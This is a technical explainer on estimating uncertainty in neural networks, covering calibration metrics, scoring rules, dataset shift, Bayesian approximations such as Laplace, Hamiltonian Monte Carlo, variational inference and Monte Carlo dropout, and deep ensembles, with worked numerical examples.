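# Uncertainty estimates from neural networks for regression and classification: deep ensembles, evidential networks and calibration under dataset shift

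## What predictive uncertainty is and how it is scored

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to examples. In classification, the network takes an input such as an X-ray and picks one label from a fixed list. In regression, it returns a number, such as a price or a temperature. Uncertainty estimation means getting the network to also report how likely its answer is to be wrong. A hospital can then send the doubtful scans to a radiologist, and a laboratory can spend its labelling budget on the examples that would improve the model most.

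High accuracy does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, mistook for a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and for a stone wall with 88%. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace work on the problem back to 1992, before modern deep learning. Bayesian neural networks treat the weights as uncertain. Deep ensembles train several networks separately and average their predictions. Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities after training, and evidential networks output the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. Each method produces a predictive distribution, the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible labels or values for one input, so the same definitions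 and scores apply to all of them.

### From raw outputs to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these, 0.67, is the classifier's confidence. Softmax guarantees that the numbers are positive and add up to one. Nothing in it guarantees that they match how often the labels turn out to be right. Triple every logit and the ranking of the labels stays the same, and so does the accuracy, but the confidence jumps to 0.95. (Temperature scaling, a form of recalibration, uses this freedom by dividing all the logits by one fitted number.)

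For each input, a regression network can output a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which define a normal distribution over the possible values. The variance can differ from input to input. The interval from $\mu - 1.96\,\sigma$ to $\mu + 1.96\,\sigma$ contains 95% of the probability.

### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

A prediction of 50% can reflect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a foreign word. Watching more tosses of a fair coin does not help anyone predict the next one. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would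 settle it. The distinction may not matter to someone who must decide immediately, but it is important when they can wait, refuse to answer or collect more examples.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model class and on the features that describe each input. If two classes overlap when a classifier sees only one measurement, the uncertainty in the region of overlap is aleatoric, because further examples with the same single measurement will overlap too. Adding a second measurement that separates the classes removes that uncertainty, but the larger model is harder to fit, so epistemic uncertainty rises. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, make the same point with a die, whose roll is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic details of the throw. They add that, in standard quantum mechanics, no richer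 model makes radioactive decay predictable. For ordinary machine learning, Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, which seems right.

### Splitting entropy over a set of models

A single predictive distribution cannot show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half for heads, but for the second coin many other values of that probability remain plausible. Most methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty therefore keep a set of models and compare their predictions.

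The usual measure is Shannon entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 bit when two labels have half each. For $M$ models with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

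The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which model was right. The mutual information $I$, which is zero when all the models agree, represents epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes $I$ as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters.

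Two sets of models with the same averaged prediction show the difference:

| Predictions of the models | Average prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half give (0.9, 0.1), half give (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

When every model gives (0.5, 0.5), the models agree that the input is ambiguous. In the other set each model is fairly sure of itself and half of them must be badly wrong, so a few more labelled examples might settle the question. (In regression the variance splits in a similar way.)

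Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, tested whether the split is useful in practice. They sampled 750 points, mostly in three clusters, from a curve with uneven noise. Mutual information was highest in the thinly sampled gaps, where a new label would be most informative, while total entropy did not identify the gaps. They then used each quantity to choose which points to label over 150 rounds, and measured the average log-density that the resulting model gave to held-out data (higher is better). Choosing by mutual information scored better on the uneven-noise problem, at −1.79 against −1.92 for total entropy, and the difference was clearer on a small simulated control task, at 1.18 against 0.57. The choice made no real difference on a problem where the outcomes fell along two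 separate curves. These were toy problems with tiny networks, but they show a case in which using total entropy alone leads to labelling the wrong points.

The equation is correct, but researchers disagree about what its two terms measure. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that mutual information is not highest when ignorance is greatest. If the models in a two-class problem are spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, the standard picture of knowing nothing, the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. If half the models are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, it is a full bit, even though this rules out every probability in between. They also point out that the average entropy is computed from the same models whose knowledge is in doubt, so it is a current estimate of the noise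 in the data and may be too high or too low. A typical ensemble has only five to ten networks, which also makes the estimates coarse. Mutual information therefore seems safer for ranking inputs by how much the models disagree than for measuring ignorance in absolute terms.

### Calibration and interval coverage

Predicted probabilities can be checked only over many cases, because a single patient with a predicted 70% chance of a disease either has it or does not. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the standard reading: among all patients to whom a calibrated model assigns 70%, about 70% have the disease. If $f(X)$ is the predicted probability and $Y$ is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, calibration requires $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X)$.

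With more than two labels, this requirement has several versions. The most common covers only the label that the classifier ranks first, so that predictions with confidence 0.9, for example, should be right 90% of the time. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) illustrates what this omits with a diagnosis of 50% for a benign tumour, 10% for an aggressive cancer and 40% for a long list of other conditions. The 10% may matter most to the patient, but a top-label check does not include it. Other versions check the probability of each class separately, or require the whole vector of probabilities to be calibrated, which is harder to meet and to test.

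Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the top-label version into one number. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$.

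For regression, the closest counterpart is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals. Intervals with a stated level of 95% should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Lower coverage means the intervals are too narrow, and higher coverage means they are too wide. Haußmann and colleagues stress that correct coverage at one level does not imply correct coverage at others. A model can have good 95% intervals and poor 50% intervals, so careful studies plot coverage over the whole range of levels. Coverage is also an average over inputs. If the intervals contain 99% of the outcomes for the easy half of the inputs and 91% for the hard half, overall coverage is exactly 95%, even though the intervals for hard inputs miss more often than their stated level implies. Correct coverage for each individual input is a much stronger requirement, and no method can generally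 guarantee it without further assumptions.

### Scores that reward true probabilities

Calibration and coverage compare groups of predictions with observed frequencies, while a scoring rule scores each prediction against the actual outcome. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Two proper rules appear in almost every study of neural network uncertainty.

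Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and there is no upper limit. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, summed over the classes:

$$\text{BS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

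Here $y_k$ is 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the rest. The score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Published figures can look incompatible because conventions differ. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) divides the sum by the number of classes, so its score on a ten-class problem is a tenth of the summed value. Many textbooks give the score of a binary event as $(q-y)^2$, which is half of the sum over both classes.

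A short calculation shows why true probabilities minimise the expected Brier score. Let an event have true probability $p$, and let the forecast be $q$ for the event and $1-q$ for its absence. If the event occurs, the score is $2(1-q)^2$; if it does not, the score is $2q^2$. The expected score is

$$2p(1-q)^2 + 2(1-p)q^2 \;=\; 2(q-p)^2 + 2p(1-p)$$

The forecaster cannot change $2p(1-p)$, and $2(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q=p$. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.50, and a forecast of 1 scores 0.60. If the score summed absolute differences instead of squared ones, the forecast of 0.7 would have an expected score of 0.84 and the forecast of 1 only 0.60, so a forecaster could lower the expected score by exaggerating.

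NLL has the same property and also applies to regression, with a density in place of the probability. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the NLL of an outcome $y$ is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + (y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the outcome lies 2 units from the predicted mean, the NLL is 2.92 for a standard deviation of 1, 2.11 for a standard deviation of 2, and 2.43 for a standard deviation of 4. A small predicted variance gives a high NLL when the error is large, but increasing the variance also increases the first term, whatever the error.

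The two rules treat rare events differently. Ovadia and colleagues note that NLL can put too much weight on very small probabilities, and that the Brier score barely responds to them. If an event occurs after a two-class model gave it a probability of 0.01, the Brier score is 1.96 and the NLL is 4.6. If the model had given it 0.0001, the Brier score would rise only to 1.9996, but the NLL would double to 9.2. This difference is a good reason to report both.

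### Calibrated and useless

The Brier score also splits into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies for different forecasts are from the overall rate, so it is high when the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate and is the same for every forecaster.

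The 200 predictions from the ECE example can serve again, this time as forecasts that a patient has a disease. Of the 100 patients at 0.9, 80 have it, and of the 100 at 0.6, 60 have it, so the overall rate is 0.7. Summed over both classes, the parts are:

- Reliability: $2 \times (0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0^2) = 0.01$
- Resolution: $2 \times (0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2) = 0.02$
- Uncertainty: $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$

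The Brier score is therefore $0.01 - 0.02 + 0.42 = 0.41$. A model that ignores the patient and always reports the base rate, 0.7, is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 70% of its patients have the disease. But it gives the sick and the healthy the same number, so its resolution is zero and nobody could use it to decide whom to treat. Its Brier score is 0.42, slightly worse than that of the miscalibrated model. Using calibration error alone reverses the ranking, with 0 for the uninformative model and 0.05 for the informative one. Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme example, a classifier that answers 0.5 for every picture in a collection of half dogs and half cats. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a low value means little unless accuracy or a proper score is reported with it.

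### How the bins change the answer

Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the choice of bins. If 70 of the 100 predictions at confidence 0.6 in the example were correct, the model would be underconfident by 0.1 in that group and overconfident by 0.1 in the other. With a bin for each group, the ECE would be 0.10. With a single bin for all predictions, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.75, so the ECE would be 0.

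Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, this kind of cancellation can make the binned error smaller than the true error but never larger. They also proved that for any choice of bins, there are cases in which the binned error is zero while the true error, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.49. When they recalibrated a classifier for ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 classes, they measured an error of about 0.02 with the customary 15 bins. Using finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice as large.

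Finer bins hold fewer predictions each, so sampling noise can inflate the estimated ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes predictions that all have a confidence near 0.9, and each bin holds one prediction. The gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin is about 0.1 if the prediction is right and 0.9 if it is wrong. The expected ECE is then about $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, even though the model has no calibration error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) treats sampling noise and cancellation within bins as separate errors that an estimate has to account for.

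No choice of bins escapes the dilemma entirely. A network can output a different probability for every input, so each exact value may occur only once in the test data, and an estimate must also use data from nearby values. That works only if the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction. Chatterjee and Barber show that if a model's outputs cover some interval around a value $c$, then for any estimator there are data distributions on which its expected value differs from the true squared calibration error by nearly $c(1-c)/2$ or more, however large the sample. For outputs around 0.5, that is 0.125. Their own estimator uses no bins. It sorts the predictions by probability, multiplies the error of each one by the error of its neighbour, and averages the products. Its expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error and is close to it when miscalibration varies smoothly.

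How much the number of bins matters depends on the data. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of a language model, GPT-5.2, on multiple-choice questions and found relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's stated confidences clustered at a few values such as 95 and 100. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that label every pixel of an image, going from 20 to 50 bins barely changed the ECE of most methods and did not change their ranking. The large number of pixels per bin probably helps. A large gap between two methods on a large test set is therefore likely to be real, but a difference in the third decimal place may come from the choice of bins.

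### When the data change

All these scores measure a model's performance on particular test data. If those data come from the same source as the training data, good scores show only that the model works on data from that source. Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. In one form, called covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a camera lens gets dirty. In another, the relation itself changes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of someone who estimates a coin's bias from a series of tosses before the coin is swapped for another. Estimating the first coin's bias more carefully would not have given the right probability for the second.

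Ovadia and colleagues test classifiers separately on inputs that belong to one of the known classes and inputs that don't. A blurred or rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and ECE can all be computed as the blur gets worse. Accuracy will usually fall. Ideally, confidence falls with it, so that a model with 60% accuracy on blurred pictures also has an average confidence of about 60%. In regression, the same check uses coverage. Haußmann and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional curve with four methods. All four had close to the stated coverage inside the range of the training data, but missed it when the test included points beyond that range.

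When an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside the known classes, such as a letter B shown to a network that classifies handwritten digits, none of the network's labels is correct. NLL and the Brier score can't be computed without a true label, and accuracy is always zero. Softmax also distributes a total probability of one over the ten digits, which leaves no way to express "none of these". Researchers therefore check whether the predictive distribution is more uncertain on OOD inputs than on ordinary ones, by comparing histograms of confidence or entropy. A common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Because the letter B has no true probability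 under the ten labels, this test can show that uncertainty rose but not whether it rose by the right amount.

A method can do well on familiar data and still fail this test. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) explain why with a small example in *Calibrated and uncertain?*. After a single observation, which belongs to class 1, an estimate that matches observed frequencies gives that class a probability of 1, with no variance. An estimate that starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely gives two thirds. This caution is a bias toward 0.5, which has little effect where data are plentiful but a large effect where they are scarce. The test set lies where data are plentiful, so that is where calibration is measured. They compared six methods on three synthetic two-class datasets and found all six reasonably well calibrated. None of the four that used neural networks consistently became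 more uncertain far from the training data, although they warn against generalising beyond their datasets.

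## Bayesian neural networks and dropout, 1992 to 2016

Ordinary training gives each weight in a network a single value, but many other settings of the weights would usually fit the training examples about as well and give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. A Bayesian neural network combines the predictions from all these settings, weighting each by its plausibility. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used this idea to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. Much of the later work tried to reduce the computation this approach requires.

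### The average that nobody can compute

The calculation starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights $w$ chosen before seeing any data. A common choice is a normal distribution around zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

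The prediction for a new input $x$ is the average of all the networks' predictions, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose the weights had only three possible settings, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For one patient, these settings predict a 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 chance of disease. The most probable setting alone would give 0.9, while the average weighted by posterior probability is $0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67$. More data normally concentrate the posterior on fewer settings, which reduces the disagreement.

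The weights of a real network vary continuously, and the integral has one dimension per weight. Trying ten values for each of 82 weights would take $10^{82}$ evaluations. The integral can't be solved algebraically either, because the weights act through layers of nonlinear functions. $p(D)$, which makes the posterior integrate to one, is an integral of the same kind. Every practical method therefore replaces the posterior with something easier to handle.

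### MacKay's Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation begins with an ordinary trained network. Training finds the weights $\hat w$ that minimise

$$E(w) = -\ln p(D \mid w) - \ln p(w)$$

With a normal prior, the second term is weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so the trained weights sit at a peak of the posterior. The next step is to measure how sharply $E$ curves around that point. The slope there is zero, which leaves

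$$E(w) \approx E(\hat w) + \tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Because the posterior is proportional to $e^{-E(w)}$, this turns it into a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 means a standard deviation of 0.1. The likelihood part of $E$ is a sum over training examples, so four times as much data makes the curvature roughly four times as large and halves the standard deviation.

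In regression, the variance of a prediction is then approximately $\sigma^2 + g^\top H^{-1} g$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $g$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The second term is the epistemic part.

The Hessian $H$ is difficult to use for large networks because a network with a million weights has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that inverting it can be infeasible for large networks, and that keeping only the diagonal can make the results considerably worse. Later versions apply the method to the last layer only. The approximation is also local, so if quite different weights fit the data equally well, a normal distribution around one solution misses them.

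### Neal's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

One can also draw samples from the posterior and average the sampled networks' predictions, instead of fitting a simple distribution to it. Neal did this in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (1992) with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, then known as hybrid Monte Carlo. Physicists had devised the method for simulations in quantum chromodynamics, and Neal later recalled that its use in statistics began with neural networks.

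The method treats $E(w)$ as a landscape and the weights as the position of a ball rolling over it:

1. Give the ball a random momentum $p$, with one component per weight. Its total energy is $E(w) + \tfrac12|p|^2$.
2. Simulate its motion for a fixed number of small steps, computing the gradient of $E$ at each one.
3. If the total energy has not risen, accept the new position. If it has risen by $\Delta$, accept with probability $e^{-\Delta}$, and otherwise count the old position again.
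4. Repeat many times, discard the early positions and average the predictions of the rest.

Exact motion would conserve the total energy, but the simulation moves in finite steps, and the third step corrects for the resulting errors. With enough samples, the average gets as close as one likes to the true Bayesian prediction, which fitting a normal distribution does not guarantee.

Neal tested it on a simulated robot arm, with two inputs, two outputs and 200 noisy training examples. The network had 16 hidden units and 82 weights. One run used 500 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or 500,000 gradients over the whole training set, and took about four hours on a computer of the time. Averaging the last 250 networks gave a slightly lower test error than any conventional training run, and the networks' predictions varied more for inputs outside the training region.

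Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes so much computation that it has mostly been used as a reference. Gillis and Trappenberg point to full-data runs in 2021 that were used to check less computationally demanding approximations.

### Variational inference and Bayes by Backprop

Variational inference turns the problem back into training. One picks a simple family of distributions $q_\theta(w)$ and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The mean-field version gives each weight its own normal distribution and treats the weights as independent. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q - \ln p]$, which is zero only when the distributions are equal. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

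$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\bigr) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\bigl[\ln p(D\mid w)\bigr]}_{F(\theta)} + \ln p(D)$$

The intractable $\ln p(D)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so minimising $F$ is enough. The first term of $F$ keeps $q$ near the prior, and the second makes it fit the data.

Researchers had proposed this in 1993, but few used it because they had to work out the averages over $q$ by hand for each type of network. Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), estimated the averages by sampling instead. On a speech recognition benchmark, a network with 139,536 weights trained this way had a phoneme error rate of 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training, but it needed 384 passes through the data rather than 44. The benchmark tested only accuracy, and Graves remarked that predicting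 with just the most probable weights, which discards the spread of $q$, worked well.

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, introduced a version called Bayes by Backprop. Each training step draws standard normal noise $\epsilon$ and sets every weight to $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\sigma = \ln(1+e^{\rho})$ to keep it positive. It then computes

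$$\ln q_\theta(w) - \ln p(w) - \ln p(D \mid w)$$

which is a one-sample estimate of $F$, and updates $\mu$ and $\rho$ by gradient descent. Since the randomness comes from $\epsilon$, ordinary backpropagation supplies nearly all of the gradient. The method stores two numbers per weight, and each iteration took about twice as long as one with dropout.

Its largest network misclassified 1.32% of handwritten digits, compared with 1.36% for dropout and 1.88% for plain training. That result needed a prior that mixed a wide and a narrow normal distribution. With a single normal prior, the error was 2.04%. On a toy regression curve, the predicted intervals widened where there were no data, while those of an ordinary network became very narrow.

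Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that variational methods are known to underestimate uncertainty. One reason is the assumption that the weights are independent. If two weights each have a true posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best mean-field fit gives each a variance of only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. If the output is their sum, the fitted variance is 0.38 instead of 3.8. If the output is their difference, the fitted variance is too large, at 0.38 instead of 0.2.

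### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was already a standard guard against overfitting. During training, it sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero, with a new choice for each example. Practitioners normally switch it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. One feeds the same input through the network $T$ times, each time with different units missing, and treats the outputs $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$ as the predictions of $T$ sampled networks. In classification, their average is the predictive distribution. In regression, with average output $\bar y$, the predicted variance is

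$$\tau^{-1} + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t - \bar y)^2$$

Here $\tau^{-1}$ is the noise variance, which is the same for all inputs. In one of the paper's examples, ten passes were enough for a reasonable estimate of the mean.

The Bayesian argument runs through the same objective $F$. Let $M$ be the trained weight matrix of a layer and $z$ a list of ones and zeros, each equal to one with probability $p$. Dropping units amounts to using the random matrix $W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z)$, so dropout defines a distribution $q$ in which each column of weights is either the trained column or zero. Gal and Ghahramani put this $q$ into $F$. Estimating the data term with one random choice of units per example gives the usual dropout training loss, and the prior term becomes approximately weight decay. Anyone who trained a network with dropout and suitable weight decay had therefore been doing a form of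 variational inference already. (The posterior in question belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places distributions directly on functions and stacks them in layers.)

This shows that dropout training looks for the best $q$ of a certain form, but not that the best $q$ is a good one. In a test on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the predictions far beyond the data were wrong with or without dropout at prediction time. Leaving dropout on at least produced a wide spread of predictions there, but only with rectified linear units, a common type. With tanh units, whose outputs level off, the spread stayed bounded.

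A more serious objection is that, with an untuned dropout rate, the spread may mostly reflect the noise that dropout injects. Suppose the model is $y = wx$, the true slope is 2, and dropout removes the only weight 10% of the time. Given plenty of data, training settles on a weight of 2. At $x=1$, the output is then 2 in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest, a standard deviation of 0.6. This standard deviation is the same after a billion examples as after a thousand, whereas the exact posterior would have narrowed to almost nothing. Splitting the slope among 100 units lowers the spread to about 0.07, but it still depends on the number of units and the dropout rate, not on the amount of data. Gal and Ghahramani found that rates of 0.1 and 0.2 led to almost the same uncertainty in the carbon dioxide example with tanh units. That suggests training can compensate for the choice of rate, but the example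 used one small dataset of fixed size, so it doesn't test what happens as data accumulate.

The natural reply to this objection is to learn the dropout rate. The probabilities $p$ are parameters of $q$, as $M$ is, so training can adjust both. The data term in $F$ is a sum over examples, so the penalty for dropping a useful unit grows with the dataset, while the prior term's reward for keeping $q$ spread out does not. The best dropout rate therefore falls as data accumulate, and in the one-weight example it falls towards zero. This meets the objection as stated, but the spread of $q$ need not shrink at the same pace as that of the exact posterior. Learning the rate also complicates training, because a unit that is either on or off gives no direct gradient for the rate.

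The appeal of the method is clearest from its costs:

| Method | Training | Storage | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | Ordinary training, then computing and inverting the Hessian | Weights plus up to one entry per pair of weights | One pass plus the derivatives of the output |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Very many gradients over the full training set | Every retained network | One pass per retained network |
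| Mean-field variational inference | Slower steps than dropout | Two numbers per weight | One pass per sample of the weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Same as ordinary dropout | One set of weights | $T$ passes, which can run in parallel |

### Ten small regression datasets

Hernández-Lobato and Adams set up the comparison that later papers copied. It used ten public regression datasets, with between 308 and 515,345 examples, and networks with a single hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the two largest datasets). They trained on a random 90% of each dataset, tested on the other 10%, and repeated this 20 times for all but the two largest. Their own method, probabilistic backpropagation, also gives each weight an independent normal distribution, but it calculates how means and variances pass through the layers instead of sampling. They compared it with Graves's variational method, and Gal and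 Ghahramani then added dropout. Half of the results, converted to NLL (lower is better), are:

| Dataset | Examples | Variational inference | Probabilistic backpropagation | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | 3.43 | 1.63 | 1.55 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 2.90 | 2.57 | 2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 3.39 | 3.16 | 3.04 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
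| Song release year | 515,345 | 3.62 | 3.60 | 3.59 |

Dropout had the lowest NLL on all ten datasets. The comparison somewhat favored dropout, which made ten times as many passes through the data and had its noise level tuned on validation data, while probabilistic backpropagation needed no tuning. Gal and Ghahramani also reran the Boston housing test with the dropout rate set to zero, which leaves one ordinary network with a constant noise level. That network had an NLL of 2.59, and probabilistic backpropagation was not meaningfully better at 2.57, with a standard error of 0.09. Most of the apparent gain over variational inference on that dataset therefore did not require a distribution over weights.

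A second experiment by Hernández-Lobato and Adams is better evidence that weight uncertainty can be useful. They started with 20 labelled examples and added nine more, chosen either at random or where the predicted variance was highest. On the yacht data, choosing by variance rather than at random lowered the typical prediction error from 4.64 to 3.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and from 5.39 to 4.06 with probabilistic backpropagation. With a Laplace approximation using a diagonal Hessian, the error fell only from 15.9 to 15.5.

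By 2016, researchers in this area commonly assumed that good uncertainty estimates required approximate Bayesian inference, and the open question was which approximation to use. Hernández-Lobato and Adams listed a lack of calibrated predictions among the faults of ordinary training and argued that the Bayesian approach avoids it in principle. Their tests on ten datasets could not check this, because they scored the ordinary networks only on prediction error. On that measure, the ordinary networks beat probabilistic backpropagation on four datasets. Neither paper compared its method with an average of several ordinary networks trained separately, but work on deep ensembles soon made that comparison.

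## Deep ensembles, 2016 to 2017

Image-recognition teams were already averaging several networks to gain accuracy. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) notes that nearly all the top entries in the ImageNet competition were ensembles, and that one of them, GoogLeNet, gained five percentage points from averaging. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) asked whether averaging would also give good uncertainty estimates, without a prior or posterior. They thought Monte Carlo dropout was more plausibly an average over many networks that share weights than an approximate posterior, because an untuned dropout rate does not depend on the training data. On that view, averaging networks that share no weights was an obvious thing to try.

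### The recipe

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule. Most classifiers already have one, because the usual cross-entropy loss is NLL under another name.
2. Give each of about five networks its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffled differently each time. Adding adversarial examples is optional.
4. For a new input, average the networks' predictive distributions with equal weights.

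An adversarial example is a training input $x$ with a small change that makes the network do worse:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, and $\epsilon$ 1% of the range of each input feature. The network trains on both $x$ and $x'$ with the same label, which discourages abrupt changes in its predictions near the training points. This step proved unnecessary. It helped on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers it helped a single network and the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. In regression it made little difference on most datasets, and on the naval propulsion dataset it worsened a single network's NLL from −5.65 to −4.08.

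As *JUCAL* (2026) explains, the averaged distribution never has a higher NLL than the members do on average. If one member gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their NLLs are 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has an NLL of 0.69. The best member can still have a lower NLL than the ensemble, as it does here, but nobody knows in advance which member that will be.

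Five networks need five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage. But the networks do not interact, so they can be trained and run in parallel, and an existing training program needs almost no changes.

### Why every member trains on all the data

A common way to make the members of an ensemble differ was the bootstrap, also called bagging. Each member trains on its own sample of $N$ examples, drawn with replacement from the $N$ in the training set. The chance that a given example appears at least once in a sample is

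$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac1N\right)^N \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632$$

Each member's bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and duplicates fill the rest. That loss is worth accepting for models that always reach the same solution on the same data, since their predictions would otherwise be identical. Neural networks have many local optima, so different starting weights already lead to different solutions.

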